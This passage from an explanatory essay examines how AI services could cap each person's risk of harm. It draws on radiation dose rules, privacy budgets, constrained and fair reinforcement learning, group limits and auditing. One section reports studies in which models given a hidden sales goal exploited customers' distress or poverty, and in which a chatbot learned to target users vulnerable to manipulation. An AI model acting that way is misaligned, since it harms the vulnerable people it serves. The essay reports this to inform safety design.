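Advertisers use a simpler account called a frequency cap, such as a limit of three views of the same advertisement per person per week. Pal, Suggala and colleagues (2023), in *Blocked Collaborative Bandits*, study a recommendation system that can use each option at most $B$ times per user. The system can't learn much about one person from so few attempts, so it groups people with similar tastes and learns from the whole group. A chatbot could likewise learn the risks of its advice from many users while keeping a separate account of each person's exposure.

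*Learning Adaptive Display Exposure for Real-Time Advertising* (2018) includes a cap on the percentage of advertisements shown. Such a cap would not work as an account of each person's exposure, because someone who keeps browsing can see any number of advertisements without exceeding it.

Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for releasing statistics about people, uses a budget for lost privacy. A procedure $M$ meets the standard at level $\varepsilon$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data and any set of results $S$,

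$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] .$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means the results reveal little about whether a person's data was included. The losses from repeated releases add up, so a total budget of 1 allows ten releases at 0.1 each. In *Differential Privacy: Now it's Getting Personal* (2015), Ebadi, Sands and Schneider proposed a separate budget for each person. When one person's budget runs out, the system leaves their data out of later calculations but keeps using everyone else's.

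In advertising and data analysis, people usually lose little when their allowance runs out, but a radiation worker may lose paid work and a patient may lose useful advice.

### When the allowance runs out

The system still has to respond to someone who has no allowance left. In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues tested a version of their method that rules out actions whose expected future cost would break the budget. If this rules out every action, the system takes the one with the lowest expected future cost. For a chatbot, this might mean referring the person to a doctor or passing the conversation to a human.

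Referrals use none of a person's allowance in the invented service, so the system can always fall back on them, but they are not always safe. A person might use up the allowance on routine questions by October and have a crisis in December, when a referral could be the most dangerous response. Developers could reserve part of the allowance for emergencies, or let the system exceed the limit when every alternative is worse for the person. HSE makes a similar exception for rescue crews.

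People may also try to avoid the cut-off. In 2012 the Japanese newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* reported that a subcontractor at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had told workers to cover their dosimeters with lead, which would have let them work there longer. A chatbot user could get a new allowance much more easily, by opening a second account.

#### Several people or several accounts

Someone with two logins has two allowances and could receive 200 micromorts without either account exceeding its limit. If a couple share one login, the system counts both people's risks against the same allowance. Neither can exceed the limit if the estimates are right, but they may lose access to detailed advice early. Sharing also makes the estimates worse, because the system may use a healthy partner's history to judge a question from an ill one.

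Linking each person's accounts would prevent people from getting several risk allowances, but it requires some proof of identity. Most chatbot users would probably find that excessive for ordinary questions, so a developer could require proof only for the riskiest kinds of advice.

Bystanders have no account. A robotaxi company could recognise pedestrians by their faces and record their encounters with its cars, but this would seriously invade their privacy. It could instead keep an account for each street crossing, as though the same person stood there during every shift. Once the account reached 100 micromorts, the company would have to choose other routes or make its cars safer at that crossing. This method overstates the risk to people who cross only once, but it protects the crossing guard without identifying anyone.

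#### The privacy of the record

Even a total alone can reveal something about a person's health. In the invented service, detailed advice exposes people in group A to 0.1 micromorts of risk per conversation and people in group B to 2. Anyone who saw 2 micromorts deducted from an account after one conversation could infer that its owner was seriously ill.

Keeping the balance on the user's device would stop the company from building a central list of ill people. However, a user could then restore the full allowance by deleting the file. A developer can also record less detail, but that would make past charges harder to correct when the risk estimates change.

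#### The choice of window

If every account resets on 1 January, a person could receive 100 micromorts on 31 December and another 100 the next day. A rolling window, which always counts the previous 365 days, prevents this but requires recording the date of each charge. A monthly allowance of about 8 micromorts would also keep risk from being concentrated in a short period, but someone who needs a lot of help in one bad month would get only four detailed conversations.

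Longer windows are more flexible but can allow a large risk in a short time. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, study tasks that never restart. Their tally also never restarts, so unused allowance can offset later costs. If an exposure account worked this way, a person exposed to no risk for nine years could be exposed to 1,000 micromorts in the tenth. ICRP's combination of a five-year average and a one-year maximum limits this build-up.

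Yu and colleagues also replace the sudden cut-off with a gradual penalty on further cost, which is zero while the tally is in surplus and rises with overspending up to a fixed maximum. They prove that total overspending after $T$ steps grows at most roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so the average per step shrinks towards zero, but the total can keep growing. This may be acceptable for electricity use or delays, but it's a weak guarantee for a limit on a person's risk of death.

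### Meeting the limit by replacing people

An employer or developer with perfect accounts can still meet a per-person limit by spreading the same risk over more people. Suppose a repair in a nuclear plant exposes workers to a combined 200 mSv each year. At HSE's 1992 rate, this is 0.01 expected deaths.

| Workers | Dose for each | Risk of fatal cancer for each | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
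| 10 | 20 mSv | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 2 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |

Hiring 100 workers instead of 10 cuts each worker's recorded dose to a tenth but doesn't prevent any deaths. It may even cause more deaths, because each worker could also be exposed on the way in and out. If that added 0.2 mSv per worker, the total dose would be 220 mSv with 100 workers, compared with 202 mSv with 10.

HSE anticipated this problem in *Reducing risks, protecting people*. It warns that an employer might claim that a hazard needs no controls because nobody is exposed for long, when exposures are short only because workers are "periodically dismissed and replaced with others".

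Nuclear plants have relied on short-term workers. In 1974 the journalist Robert Gillette reported in *Science* on the use of temporary workers at a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant in West Valley, New York. The Japanese writer Kunio Horie took jobs at three nuclear power stations in the late 1970s. His book, whose title translates as *Nuclear Gypsies*, describes the lives of subcontracted labourers who moved from plant to plant.

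If a repair is urgent and nobody can reduce the radiation in time, dividing the dose among more people may be the fairest option, for the reasons Frick gives. Dividing the dose is evasion when an employer hires more people instead of installing shielding or using a robot. HSE tells its inspectors that if a safety measure moves risk from the same hazard onto other people, the added risk counts against the measure's benefit. By this reasoning, moving the dose from 10 workers to 100 has no benefit, because the new workers' risk cancels out the reduction for the original ones.

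The same thing can happen in an AI service without anyone planning it. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users at any time and each receives 100 micromorts in six months. If everyone then leaves and new users take their place, 20,000 people use the service in a year and nobody exceeds the limit, but the service causes 2 expected deaths. If the same 10,000 people had stayed all year, the limit would have kept expected deaths to at most 1.

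#### A fixed pattern of exposure

One remedy is to assess the risk to a hypothetical person who stays for the full period. For the chatbot, this person would receive 200 micromorts in a year, twice the limit, even though every real user leaves after six months. HSE's guidance for inspectors also says that companies should not assess risk "in a slice of time".

Each person's exposure account is still necessary, because some real people may receive more risk than the hypothetical person. Checking the fixed pattern reveals dangers that the accounts miss because people come and go.

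#### A total budget beside the limit

A fixed pattern does not stop an employer from creating 100 permanent jobs with 2 mSv a year each. Nobody is replaced, and each job carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, but the expected deaths are still 0.01 a year. A total budget of 0.005 expected deaths a year would rule out both this arrangement and the one with 10 workers. The employer would have to halve the combined dose, which hiring more people would not do. ICRP's advice to keep down the number of people exposed, as well as their doses, serves a similar purpose.

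The total has to include contractors, or a company could leave risk out of its total by outsourcing the work. A chatbot developer would likewise have to count former users and people who use the model through other companies' products.

A fixed total budget can be too strict for a growing service. If the number of users doubles, the average risk per person must halve, even if the service prevents far more deaths than it causes. If the budget instead grew with the number of users, it would become an average again, and adding low-risk users would allow more risk to others, up to the per-person limit. A developer could instead assign a fixed penalty to each expected death. The service could then grow without this loophole, but the total number of deaths would no longer be capped.

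## Limits for groups of people

An exposure account works only if the developer can recognise each person and estimate the risk of every response. A *group limit* needs less information. It caps the average individual risk within a defined group, such as people over 80 or people with kidney disease. For a group $g$ of $n_g$ people, it requires

$$\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g} R_i \le L_g .$$

If the group is large enough, the developer can compare this average with the number of deaths in the group, which nobody can do for one person's chance of dying.

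A limit on a group's mean risk also bounds each member's risk. If $n$ people have a mean risk of at most $m$, their total risk is at most $n \cdot m$. No risk is below zero, so no member's risk can exceed $n \cdot m$, and one member's risk can reach that level only if everyone else's is zero. The bound weakens quickly as the group grows. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, it is 1 in 1,000 for a group of 10 and 1 in 100 for a group of 100.

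| People in the group | Highest risk that one member could bear |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 or more | Certain death |

The limit for a group of one is the per-person limit. The limit for a group that contains everyone is the average budget, expressed per person per year instead of per conversation. Markov's inequality applies to each group as it does to the whole population, so at most half of a group's members can be at or above twice the group's limit.

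In the invented medicines service, a group limit of 1 in 10,000 for group B, the seriously ill users, has the same weakness as a stricter total budget. The chatbot could comply by giving half of these users full advice, which exposes them to twice the limit, and giving the other half none. The limit keeps risk from concentrating on the group as a whole, but it doesn't control how that risk is divided among the members.

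### Dividing by the size of the group

A developer might instead cap each group's total risk, for example at one expected death a year. This would leave small groups almost unprotected.

| Group | People | Average risk if the group uses its whole allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 990,000 | 1 in 990,000 |
| Group B | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| People with a certain rare disease | 100 | 1 in 100 |

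Many published methods avoid the problem by averaging within each group. In *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), Wen, Bastani and Topcu require the average reward to be the same for a majority and a minority group, such as by having a bank lend to both equally often. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022), Deng, Sun and colleagues compare each group's probability of a favourable decision. They treat each group's share of the population as known, perhaps from a census.

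Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, leave out the division. They attach groups to the states of a system and define the value that group $g$ receives from a policy as

$$V^g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\,g(s_t)\Big],$$

where $g(s)$ is 1 if state $s$ belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. They then require every group's value to be at least $\alpha$. Because $V^g$ is a total, a group of ten must receive as much as a group of ten thousand, so a common floor on reward favours small groups. A common ceiling on cost would do the reverse and allow small groups a much higher risk per head.

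A small change fixes this. Eaton and colleagues allow a separate threshold for each group, and a developer can make it proportional to the group's size. With the same limit $L$ for every group, the condition becomes

$$\sum_{i\in g}\,(R_i - L) \le 0 .$$

The left side is the group's total excess over the limit. Requiring it to be zero or less is the same as requiring the group's average risk to be at most $L$.

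The two forms also differ when training stops slightly short of full compliance. If expected deaths still exceed the limit by 0.1, this adds about 1 in 10 million to each person's risk in a group of 990,000, but 1 in 1,000 in a group of 100. The developer should therefore set the tolerance per person too.

### Ceilings and gaps

Much of the research on groups in reinforcement learning caps the difference between groups instead of the level in each one. Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, require the average returns of any two groups to differ by no more than a margin $\varepsilon$. The equivalent for risk, with $\bar R_g$ as the average in group $g$, is

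$$|\bar R_g - \bar R_h| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every pair of groups } g \text{ and } h .$$

A policy can satisfy a limit on the difference in average risk between groups by making the safer group less safe. For example, if two groups start with average risks of 10 and 80 micromorts a year, the policy could raise the first group's risk instead of lowering the second's.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
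|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10 | 80 | 70 |
| Safer for group 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| More dangerous for group 1 | 70 | 80 | 10 |

The second and third policies both meet a cap of 10 on the gap, but only the second meets a ceiling of 50 for each group.

The multiplier method shows how training could arrive at the third policy. With a price $\lambda$ on the gap, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\big(\bar R_2 - \bar R_1 - \varepsilon\big).$$

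Group 1's risk has a plus sign once the brackets are removed, so training rewards the policy by $\lambda$ for each unit of risk it adds to this safer group. A ceiling never does this, because its multipliers only penalise risk.

Satija and colleagues saw the effect in their experiments. In one, small and large simulated agents crossed a maze to reach a goal, and only the small agents could take a shortcut through a narrow opening. A tight cap on the gap delayed the small agents' learning until the large ones had learned to reach the goal consistently. The researchers acknowledge that their method penalises the group that does better, and they warn against using it where that would be unsuitable. They would prefer to help the group that does worse, perhaps by changing the environment. That could mean widening the opening in the maze or, in the medicines service, developing the checked advice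 that halves the risk to group B.

Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, criticise Satija and colleagues' method and Wen, Bastani and Topcu's because neither penalises a policy for lowering one group's outcomes without improving another's. Blandin and Kash instead train on a weighted sum of the decision-maker's profit, the groups' outcomes and the equality between groups. Lowering a group's outcomes then reduces the second term. Not every choice of weights rules out such harm, but they prove that some do.

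A rule that puts the worst-off group first avoids the problem more directly. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) compares such a rule with an equality rule in a model where a decision-maker accepts or rejects people from two groups. Giving more weight to the worst-off group never lowers either group's acceptance rate there, while giving more weight to equality can lower the advantaged group's rate.

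A similar result holds for risk. Suppose some policy gives every group the same risk $e$. The policy that minimises the highest group risk then keeps every group's risk at $e$ or below, so no group is worse off than under the equal policy.

Protecting the better-off group makes it harder to reduce disparity when resources are limited. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) studies environmental policies for communities with high and low poverty. The policy with the smallest disparity gave the low-poverty group less than the policy that maximised total benefit did. Guaranteeing that group what it would have received from the maximising policy on a 20% budget required a budget of at least 30%, and the disparity was larger than without the guarantee.

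There is still a reason to look at gaps between groups. A ceiling of 50 micromorts allows one group an average risk of 1 and another an average risk of 49, and a difference that large could be a sign of discrimination. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group, so that a policy can't create equality by making the better-off group worse off. An AI service could apply the ceiling first and then cap the gap between groups, with a rule against raising any group's risk to meet the cap.

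Measuring risk over the year also avoids a weakness of gap constraints, which can hold on one task but fail on another. In a simulation with two groups and two similar tasks, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025, *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*) found that Satija and colleagues' method kept the gap small on the task it trained on but exceeded the allowed gap on the other. A person's yearly risk includes the risk from every kind of conversation, so a limit on it covers all tasks, provided the developer has estimated the risk in each.

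#### Whom to compare

*Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Marrero, 2026) uses groups to improve poor outcomes without setting a fixed limit. It groups patients with high blood pressure by their risk of heart disease and stroke. In each group, it finds the patient with the best expected outcome and trains the other patients' treatment plans towards that outcome without lowering it. In simulations, this gave patients more healthy years of life and more consistent results than earlier methods did.

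The method depends on grouping patients sensibly. Chen and Marrero note that it may not be medically or ethically desirable to give similar outcomes to a 45-year-old with mild high blood pressure and an 80-year-old with several illnesses. A ceiling on risk depends less on how comparable the patients are, because it doesn't rely on everyone being able to do as well as the healthiest member. But a mixed group's average risk can still be low when its frailest members face high risk.

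### Where groups overlap

People belong to many groups at once, and limits set for each group separately can fail to protect people who belong to a particular combination of groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with race and gender. A classifier that selects only black men and white women selects half of each race and half of each gender, but never selects a black woman or a white man.

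The same pattern can occur with risk. Suppose four groups of equal size have these average risks, in micromorts a year.

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 65 and over | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All ages | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A limit of 1 for each sex and each age group is met exactly, although half of the people bear twice that risk.

Risk can be more concentrated when there are more attributes. Suppose ten yes-or-no attributes split a population into 1,024 equal cells. People who have all ten attributes face a risk of 512, as do people who have none, and everyone else faces zero. Each of the 20 groups defined by having or lacking one attribute contains 512 cells, exactly one of which is dangerous, so its average risk is 1. All 20 groups meet the limit, but people in the two dangerous cells bear 512 times the permitted average.

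An optimiser can produce such patterns without anyone intending it. Penn Engineering's *Combatting Fairness Gerrymandering with Socially Conscious Algorithms* describes algorithms that equalise error rates separately by race, gender and income, but produce very unfair rates for poor black women. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data.

Setting a limit for every combination of attributes is one remedy, but $d$ attributes require $2^d$ limits, counting combinations that use only some of the attributes. Twenty attributes give about a million groups, and thirty give about a billion.

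A developer also cannot protect every possible set of people. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. Similarly, any service that kills someone would break a limit for the group "people the service killed". Developers must therefore define groups by characteristics that people have before the harm occurs.

### A learner and a regulator

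Eaton and colleagues handle large numbers of groups by treating training as a game between two algorithms. The learner searches for a policy with a high reward, and the regulator searches for the group that fares worst under that policy. Eaton and colleagues define the game for rewards, but it can be adapted to risk. In the simplest version, each round has four steps.

1. The learner finds the policy with the highest reward, after subtracting a surcharge on the risk to each group.
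2. The regulator searches for the group with the largest total excess over its limit, averaged over the policies so far.
3. The regulator puts a fixed surcharge $C$ on that group's risk, or no surcharge if every group is within its limit.
4. The new policy and surcharge enter the running averages that both algorithms use in the next round.

A group's average surcharge is therefore $C$ times the share of rounds in which the regulator picked that group. In the invented service, group B needs a surcharge of 100,000 per expected death on top of the common price. If $C$ is 250,000, the regulator would pick group B in about 40% of rounds.

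#### Searching through $2^d$ groups

The regulator only needs a method that finds the worst group, not a list of all the groups. Finding that group is much like fitting a rule to data, because the method searches for the combination of characteristics that best picks out people whose risk is above the limit.

Kearns and colleagues earlier used a similar game for classifiers and proved that searching for the worst group is hard in the worst case, even when groups are defined by simple combinations of attributes. Standard learning methods often handle such problems well in practice. But if the search misses the worst group, training adds no extra penalty for that group's risk, and the guarantee fails.

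Eaton and colleagues also need to keep the regulator's choices from changing too sharply between rounds. One of their algorithms does this by adding random noise to the scores that guide the search. Adding noise to each of a billion groups would be impractical, so the algorithm adds it to a small set of example profiles, chosen so that any two groups differ on at least one profile.

For groups defined by combinations of $d$ characteristics, $d$ profiles are enough, each with every characteristic except one. A group includes the profile that lacks only kidney disease unless the group requires kidney disease. Checking which of the $d$ profiles a group includes therefore reveals exactly which characteristics it requires. The number of rounds then grows with a power of $d$ instead of doubling with each new characteristic.

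The four-step version above doesn't need these profiles, but its guarantee is weaker. It eventually reaches the right solution, but it can be extremely slow in the worst case.

#### The experiment

Eaton and colleagues tested the four-step version on a simulated network. At each step, the system moved to a neighbouring node or stayed where it was. They sorted the nodes into three groups by their number of links and gave the groups rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per step. Without constraints, the best policy is to go to a node with a reward of 0.3 and stay there.

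They then required each group to receive an average reward of at least 0.04 per step. All three groups met this minimum after a few rounds. Raising the minimum brought the groups' rewards closer together but reduced the total reward.

The middle group contained only one node, which yields 0.2 per visit. Because the limits applied to each group's total without dividing by group size, the policy had to spend at least a fifth of its time at this node to collect the required 0.04 per step. The node therefore stood out in an otherwise fairly even pattern of visits.

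The experiment shows that the game can work, but it used three groups that do not overlap, so it hardly tests the method's main purpose. The case for using the method with millions of combinations depends on the proofs and on how well the search performs.

#### Mixtures that comply only on average

The game produces a mixture of policies, and the mixture may comply even if some of its policies do not. In the invented service, half of the policies might give group B full advice, at 200 micromorts a year for each person, and the other half might give no advice. The average is 100 micromorts, which equals the limit. If the developer draws one policy at random and uses it for a year, there is a 50% chance that all 10,000 people in group B will face twice the limit.

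Eaton and colleagues propose counting only violations, so that slack under one policy cannot cancel an excess under another. Let $h^g(\pi)$ be the amount by which policy $\pi$ breaks group $g$'s limit, negative if there is room to spare, and let $D$ be the mixture. Their formula is

$$\max\big\{\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim D}[h^g(\pi)],\,0\,\big\} \le 0 .$$

Like Pandit and colleagues' penalty, this takes the average first, so slack can still cancel an excess. Eaton and colleagues note that exactly the same mixtures satisfy the constraint before and after the change. The mixture above still passes because its average excess is zero.

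To exclude it, the developer has to remove negative values for each policy before averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim D}\big[\max\{h^g(\pi),\,0\}\big] \le 0 .$$

The mixture above then has an average excess of 50 micromorts and fails. Only mixtures in which every policy complies can pass. This version is harder to train for because standard reinforcement learning maximises a sum of separate scores for each step, and a policy's excess over a yearly limit is not such a sum.

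Eaton and colleagues also mention the simpler option of testing each policy individually and keeping the best one. In the invented service, the developer might then have to choose between a policy that breaks the limit and one that gives group B no advice, unless the developer adds policies that give advice part of the time.

### The worst-off share

A developer can also protect groups that nobody has named, by limiting the average risk among the share $\alpha$ of people who bear the most. This is the conditional value at risk, taken across people. For a population of $N$, it is

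$$W_\alpha = \max_{|g|=\alpha N}\; \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i\in g} R_i ,$$

where the maximum covers every possible group of $\alpha N$ people. A ceiling on $W_\alpha$ is therefore a group limit for every group of at least that size, including all combinations of attributes. When $\alpha$ is 1, $W_\alpha$ is the average over everyone. When $\alpha$ is $1/N$, it is the highest risk that any one person bears.

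The table gives its value in micromorts a year for four policies in the invented service. Each policy causes 2 expected deaths a year among a million people.

| Policy | Everyone | Worst-off 10% | Worst-off 1% | Worst-off 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget only | 2 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Group limit, met by giving half of group B full advice | 2 | 11.0 | 100.5 | 200 |
| Per-person limit | 2 | 10.9 | 100 | 100 |
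| Same treatment for everyone | 2 | 4.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 |

The values for shares smaller than 0.5%, down to a single person, are the same as in the last column. The choice of $\alpha$ matters most for the second policy, which puts 5,000 people at 200 micromorts. At 10%, its value is almost identical to that of the policy with a per-person limit, but at 0.5% it is twice as high.

Economists use the same measure to choose policies. *Policy Learning with $\alpha$-Expected Welfare* (2025) found that targeting the worst-off 25% or 30% gave the most robust results across several welfare goals. A share that large would protect group B poorly, because the group makes up only 1% of users. In one set of simulations, targeting the worst-off quarter improved outcomes near the bottom and reduced them near the top, compared with maximising the average. Unlike a cap on the gap, though, this measure never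 improves just because better-off people lose.

The set of worst-off people changes with the policy, which makes training harder. Reducing the risk to group B may leave heavy users as the worst off, and they then need protection. *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* (2026) explains that rescoring each person's outcome cannot turn a measure of the worst-off share into an ordinary average. The developer has to keep re-estimating the cut-off between the worst-off share and everyone else.

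#### People, episodes and deaths

Safe reinforcement learning usually applies conditional value at risk to episodes. *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024), for example, uses it to limit the costs of a robot's worst runs. If each conversation is treated as an episode, this approach can miss heavy users, whose risk builds up over many ordinary conversations.

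Like an exposure account, the measure must use estimated risks instead of actual deaths. If two people died in a year, both would be among the worst-off 1% by definition, so a figure based on actual deaths would be 200 micromorts under all four policies in the table.

Errors in the estimates make the worst-off group's risk look higher than it is. If everyone faced the same risk and the estimates had a standard deviation of half that risk, the worst-off 1% would appear to bear about 2.3 times the average, assuming normally distributed errors. The developer would then spend effort protecting people whose estimates were too high only by chance.

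### When membership is wrong

To set a limit for a named group, the developer needs to know who belongs to it. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the algorithm can observe each person's group and that nobody changes group during training, and notes that earlier work commonly assumes the same. This is reasonable for a bank that records applicants' ages, but a chatbot usually has to guess which users are seriously ill.

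Even a fairly accurate guess can weaken a group limit. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of group B and wrongly flags 1% of group A. It flags 8,000 people who are seriously ill and 9,900 who are not. If the chatbot gives them all detailed advice in every conversation, the ill people bear 200 micromorts each and the others 10. The average for the flagged group is 95, which is within a limit of 100, but each ill person in it bears twice the limit.

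The optimiser would choose this policy because advising the flagged group still earns the most reward per expected death, and advising all of its members uses only 1.7 of the 2 expected deaths in the budget. With no false alarms, the flagged group's average would be 200 and the limit would force the chatbot to cut back.

The developer could instead assume that every flagged person is seriously ill, much as HSE assesses risk for a hypothetical person. The chatbot would then give flagged people detailed advice in at most half of their conversations. This would protect the 8,000 ill people, but 9,900 others would lose advice that was safe for them. Checking a sample of flagged people would be less wasteful, because the developer could estimate the average risk only among those confirmed to be seriously ill.

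The limit on the flagged group doesn't cover the 2,000 ill people whom the classifier missed. With a total budget of 2 deaths, they are fairly safe, because little of the budget is left for unflagged users. If the budget were large enough for everyone to receive full advice, each of these ill people would bear 200 micromorts, while the average for unflagged users would be only about 10.

#### People who change groups

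Someone may be in a mental health crisis for two weeks and well for the rest of the year. Eaton and colleagues' approach suits such cases because it defines groups by the state a person is in. The developer can count the risk a person bears during the crisis towards the limit for people in crisis, and divide that risk by the time people spend in crisis.

However, a policy can influence how long people spend in crisis. A chatbot that prolonged people's crises would spread the same number of deaths over more days and so lower the measured rate. To prevent this, the developer could divide the number of deaths by the number of people who enter a crisis, or by the time that crises would last without the chatbot.

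### The objection to inferring vulnerability

People may not want a company to work out that they are ill, lonely or in debt. The inference can be wrong, it can reveal something they have told nobody, and the company could use it for other purposes, including exploiting them. Jiang and colleagues found that, when given a hidden sales goal, most of the models they tested used customers' distress or lack of money against them. Even a company with good intentions might refuse to help someone because they had been labelled "vulnerable".

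Leaving out group data does not guarantee equal treatment. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues cite earlier findings that removing sensitive attributes is largely ineffective, and Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to single out users who were vulnerable to manipulation from how they replied. Without group data, the developer also could not see if one group was bearing most of the risk.

One compromise is to use group labels for testing but not in the live service. Volunteers could tell an independent auditor about their health, and the auditor could calculate the average risk in each group without passing on anyone's details. The auditor needs little other information. In Kearns and colleagues' set-up, it sees people's protected attributes, the system's decisions and the true outcomes, but not the other data behind the decisions.

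This protects privacy but makes the chatbot less useful. In the invented service, a chatbot that cannot tell the groups apart earns a total reward of 234,000, compared with 300,000 for one that recognises group B and respects the per-person limit. Asking people directly would recover part of the difference. A user who wants more detailed advice could choose to mention an illness, and the chatbot could use that information only to make its answers safer.

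Using the worst-off share does not require group names, but it does require an estimate of each person's risk, so it raises the same privacy problem as an exposure account.

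## Checking whether a limit is met

An auditor cannot measure one person's risk. Someone with a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying in a given year will almost certainly survive it, and so will someone with ten times that risk. If one of them dies, an auditor can't tell from the death which risk that person had.

### One person, several risks

The auditor can estimate a person's risk by counting deaths among similar people, but the estimate depends on who counts as similar. Suppose a 70-year-old user of the hypothetical medicines service has kidney disease. The service exposes users over 65 to an average of 20 micromorts a year and users with kidney disease to an average of 150. Too few users belong to both groups to estimate a separate rate for them. If the limit is 100 micromorts a year, the service meets it for this user if the auditor uses the average for users over 65, but not if the auditor uses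 the average for users with kidney disease.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects all the main interpretations of probability, not only the one that defines probability as a frequency.

Adding detail about a person does not determine what their risk is. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) considers the risk that a man named Sam will die in the next 12 months. A statistician could match Sam with people of the same age, sex and smoking habits, then add further characteristics until only Sam is left. There is little evidence that the group's death rate settles on one value as the group shrinks. If deaths have fully predictable causes, complete information would put everyone's risk at 0 or 1.

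Deaths in a group reveal only its average risk, since the individual risks behind that average may be unobservable, as *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) notes. In practice, a per-person limit is therefore a limit for everyone who shares a description. With $\bar R(x)$ as the average risk among people who fit description $x$, the auditor can check only that

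$$\bar R(x) \le L \quad \text{for every description } x \text{ on a chosen list.}$$

The auditor can still expose bad risk estimates without knowing anyone's true risk by using Dawid's test, calibration, which checks whether predicted risks match observed frequencies. The estimates should match the frequencies in every subgroup that the available information can pick out, as well as the overall total. For example, if the medicines service causes 2 deaths a year among a million users, a developer who puts everyone's risk at 2 micromorts would match the total even if all the risk falls on group B, the 10,000 seriously ill users. Dawid explains that two sets of estimates that use the same information and match the frequencies in all these subgroups must agree in the long run, although they can differ about a particular person.

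### Checking from deaths alone

Suppose nobody in a group has died because of the service in $n$ person-years, where one person-year is one person using it for a year. If each person's yearly risk is $p$, the chance of seeing no deaths is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

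*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication, provided $n$ is over 30. To check that the risk of death is within a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the auditor needs 30,000 person-years without a death. That takes 11 days for a service with a million users, but 30 years for a group that makes up 0.1% of them.

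Checking narrow groups reveals concentrated risk but takes the longest. Suppose everyone in group B is over 65, and 1,000 of its members have a rare combination of illnesses. Those 1,000 bear 1,100 micromorts each, the other 9,000 members bear 100 each, and nobody outside the group bears any risk.

| Group | People | Average yearly risk in micromorts | Time without a death needed to show a risk below 100 |
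|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000,000 | 2 | 11 days |
| Users over 65 | 100,000 | 20 | 110 days |
| Group B | 10,000 | 200 | 3 years |
| People with the rare combination | 1,000 | 1,100 | 30 years |

The service would have a 94% chance of passing the 11-day check, although 1,000 people bear 11 times the limit.

Groups that meet the limit can also fail the check. If a group's true risk is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of going 30,000 person-years without a death. After one death, the auditor needs about 47,000 person-years in total.

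Proving a violation is slow too. Group B's average is twice the limit, so the auditor should expect two deaths a year instead of one. The auditor would need about nine years of records, covering about 18 deaths in the group, to have a four in five chance of telling these rates apart at the usual 5% significance level.

These calculations apply only if someone can tell which deaths the service caused. If illness alone kills an average of 50 members of group B each year, the yearly number will usually vary by about seven, which would hide two extra deaths. Developers also replace their models often, so nine years of records would cover many different chatbots.

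A statistical model can help by combining data from several groups. For example, if the auditor assumes that kidney disease multiplies the risk by the same factor at every age, they could estimate the risk for older kidney patients from separate data on older people and on kidney patients. But this assumption could be wrong for the unusual combinations of characteristics that the auditor is worried about.

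### Simulated users

A developer can instead describe a person, have a language model play that person, and run the conversation as many times as necessary. This applies HSE's hypothetical person to software. The developer doesn't have to wait for deaths and can make the description as narrow as they like.

Three studies tested chatbots this way in conversations about mental health. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) used ten profiles ranging from no suicide risk to immediate risk. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combined five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and depression, with six aims, such as getting permission for something risky. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) simulated six people,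 each at two stages of a crisis: thinking about suicide and planning it. In all three studies, a separate language model scored the chatbots' responses.

| Study | Profiles | Chatbots | Conversations | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues | 10 | 3 | 90 | Three clinicians rated each conversation |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 30 | 9 | 810 | 27 doctors rated a sample of 375 single exchanges |
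| Liao and colleagues | 6 people at 2 stages | 8 set-ups of 6 products | 960 | Six experts reviewed the scoring definitions |

#### Differences between profiles

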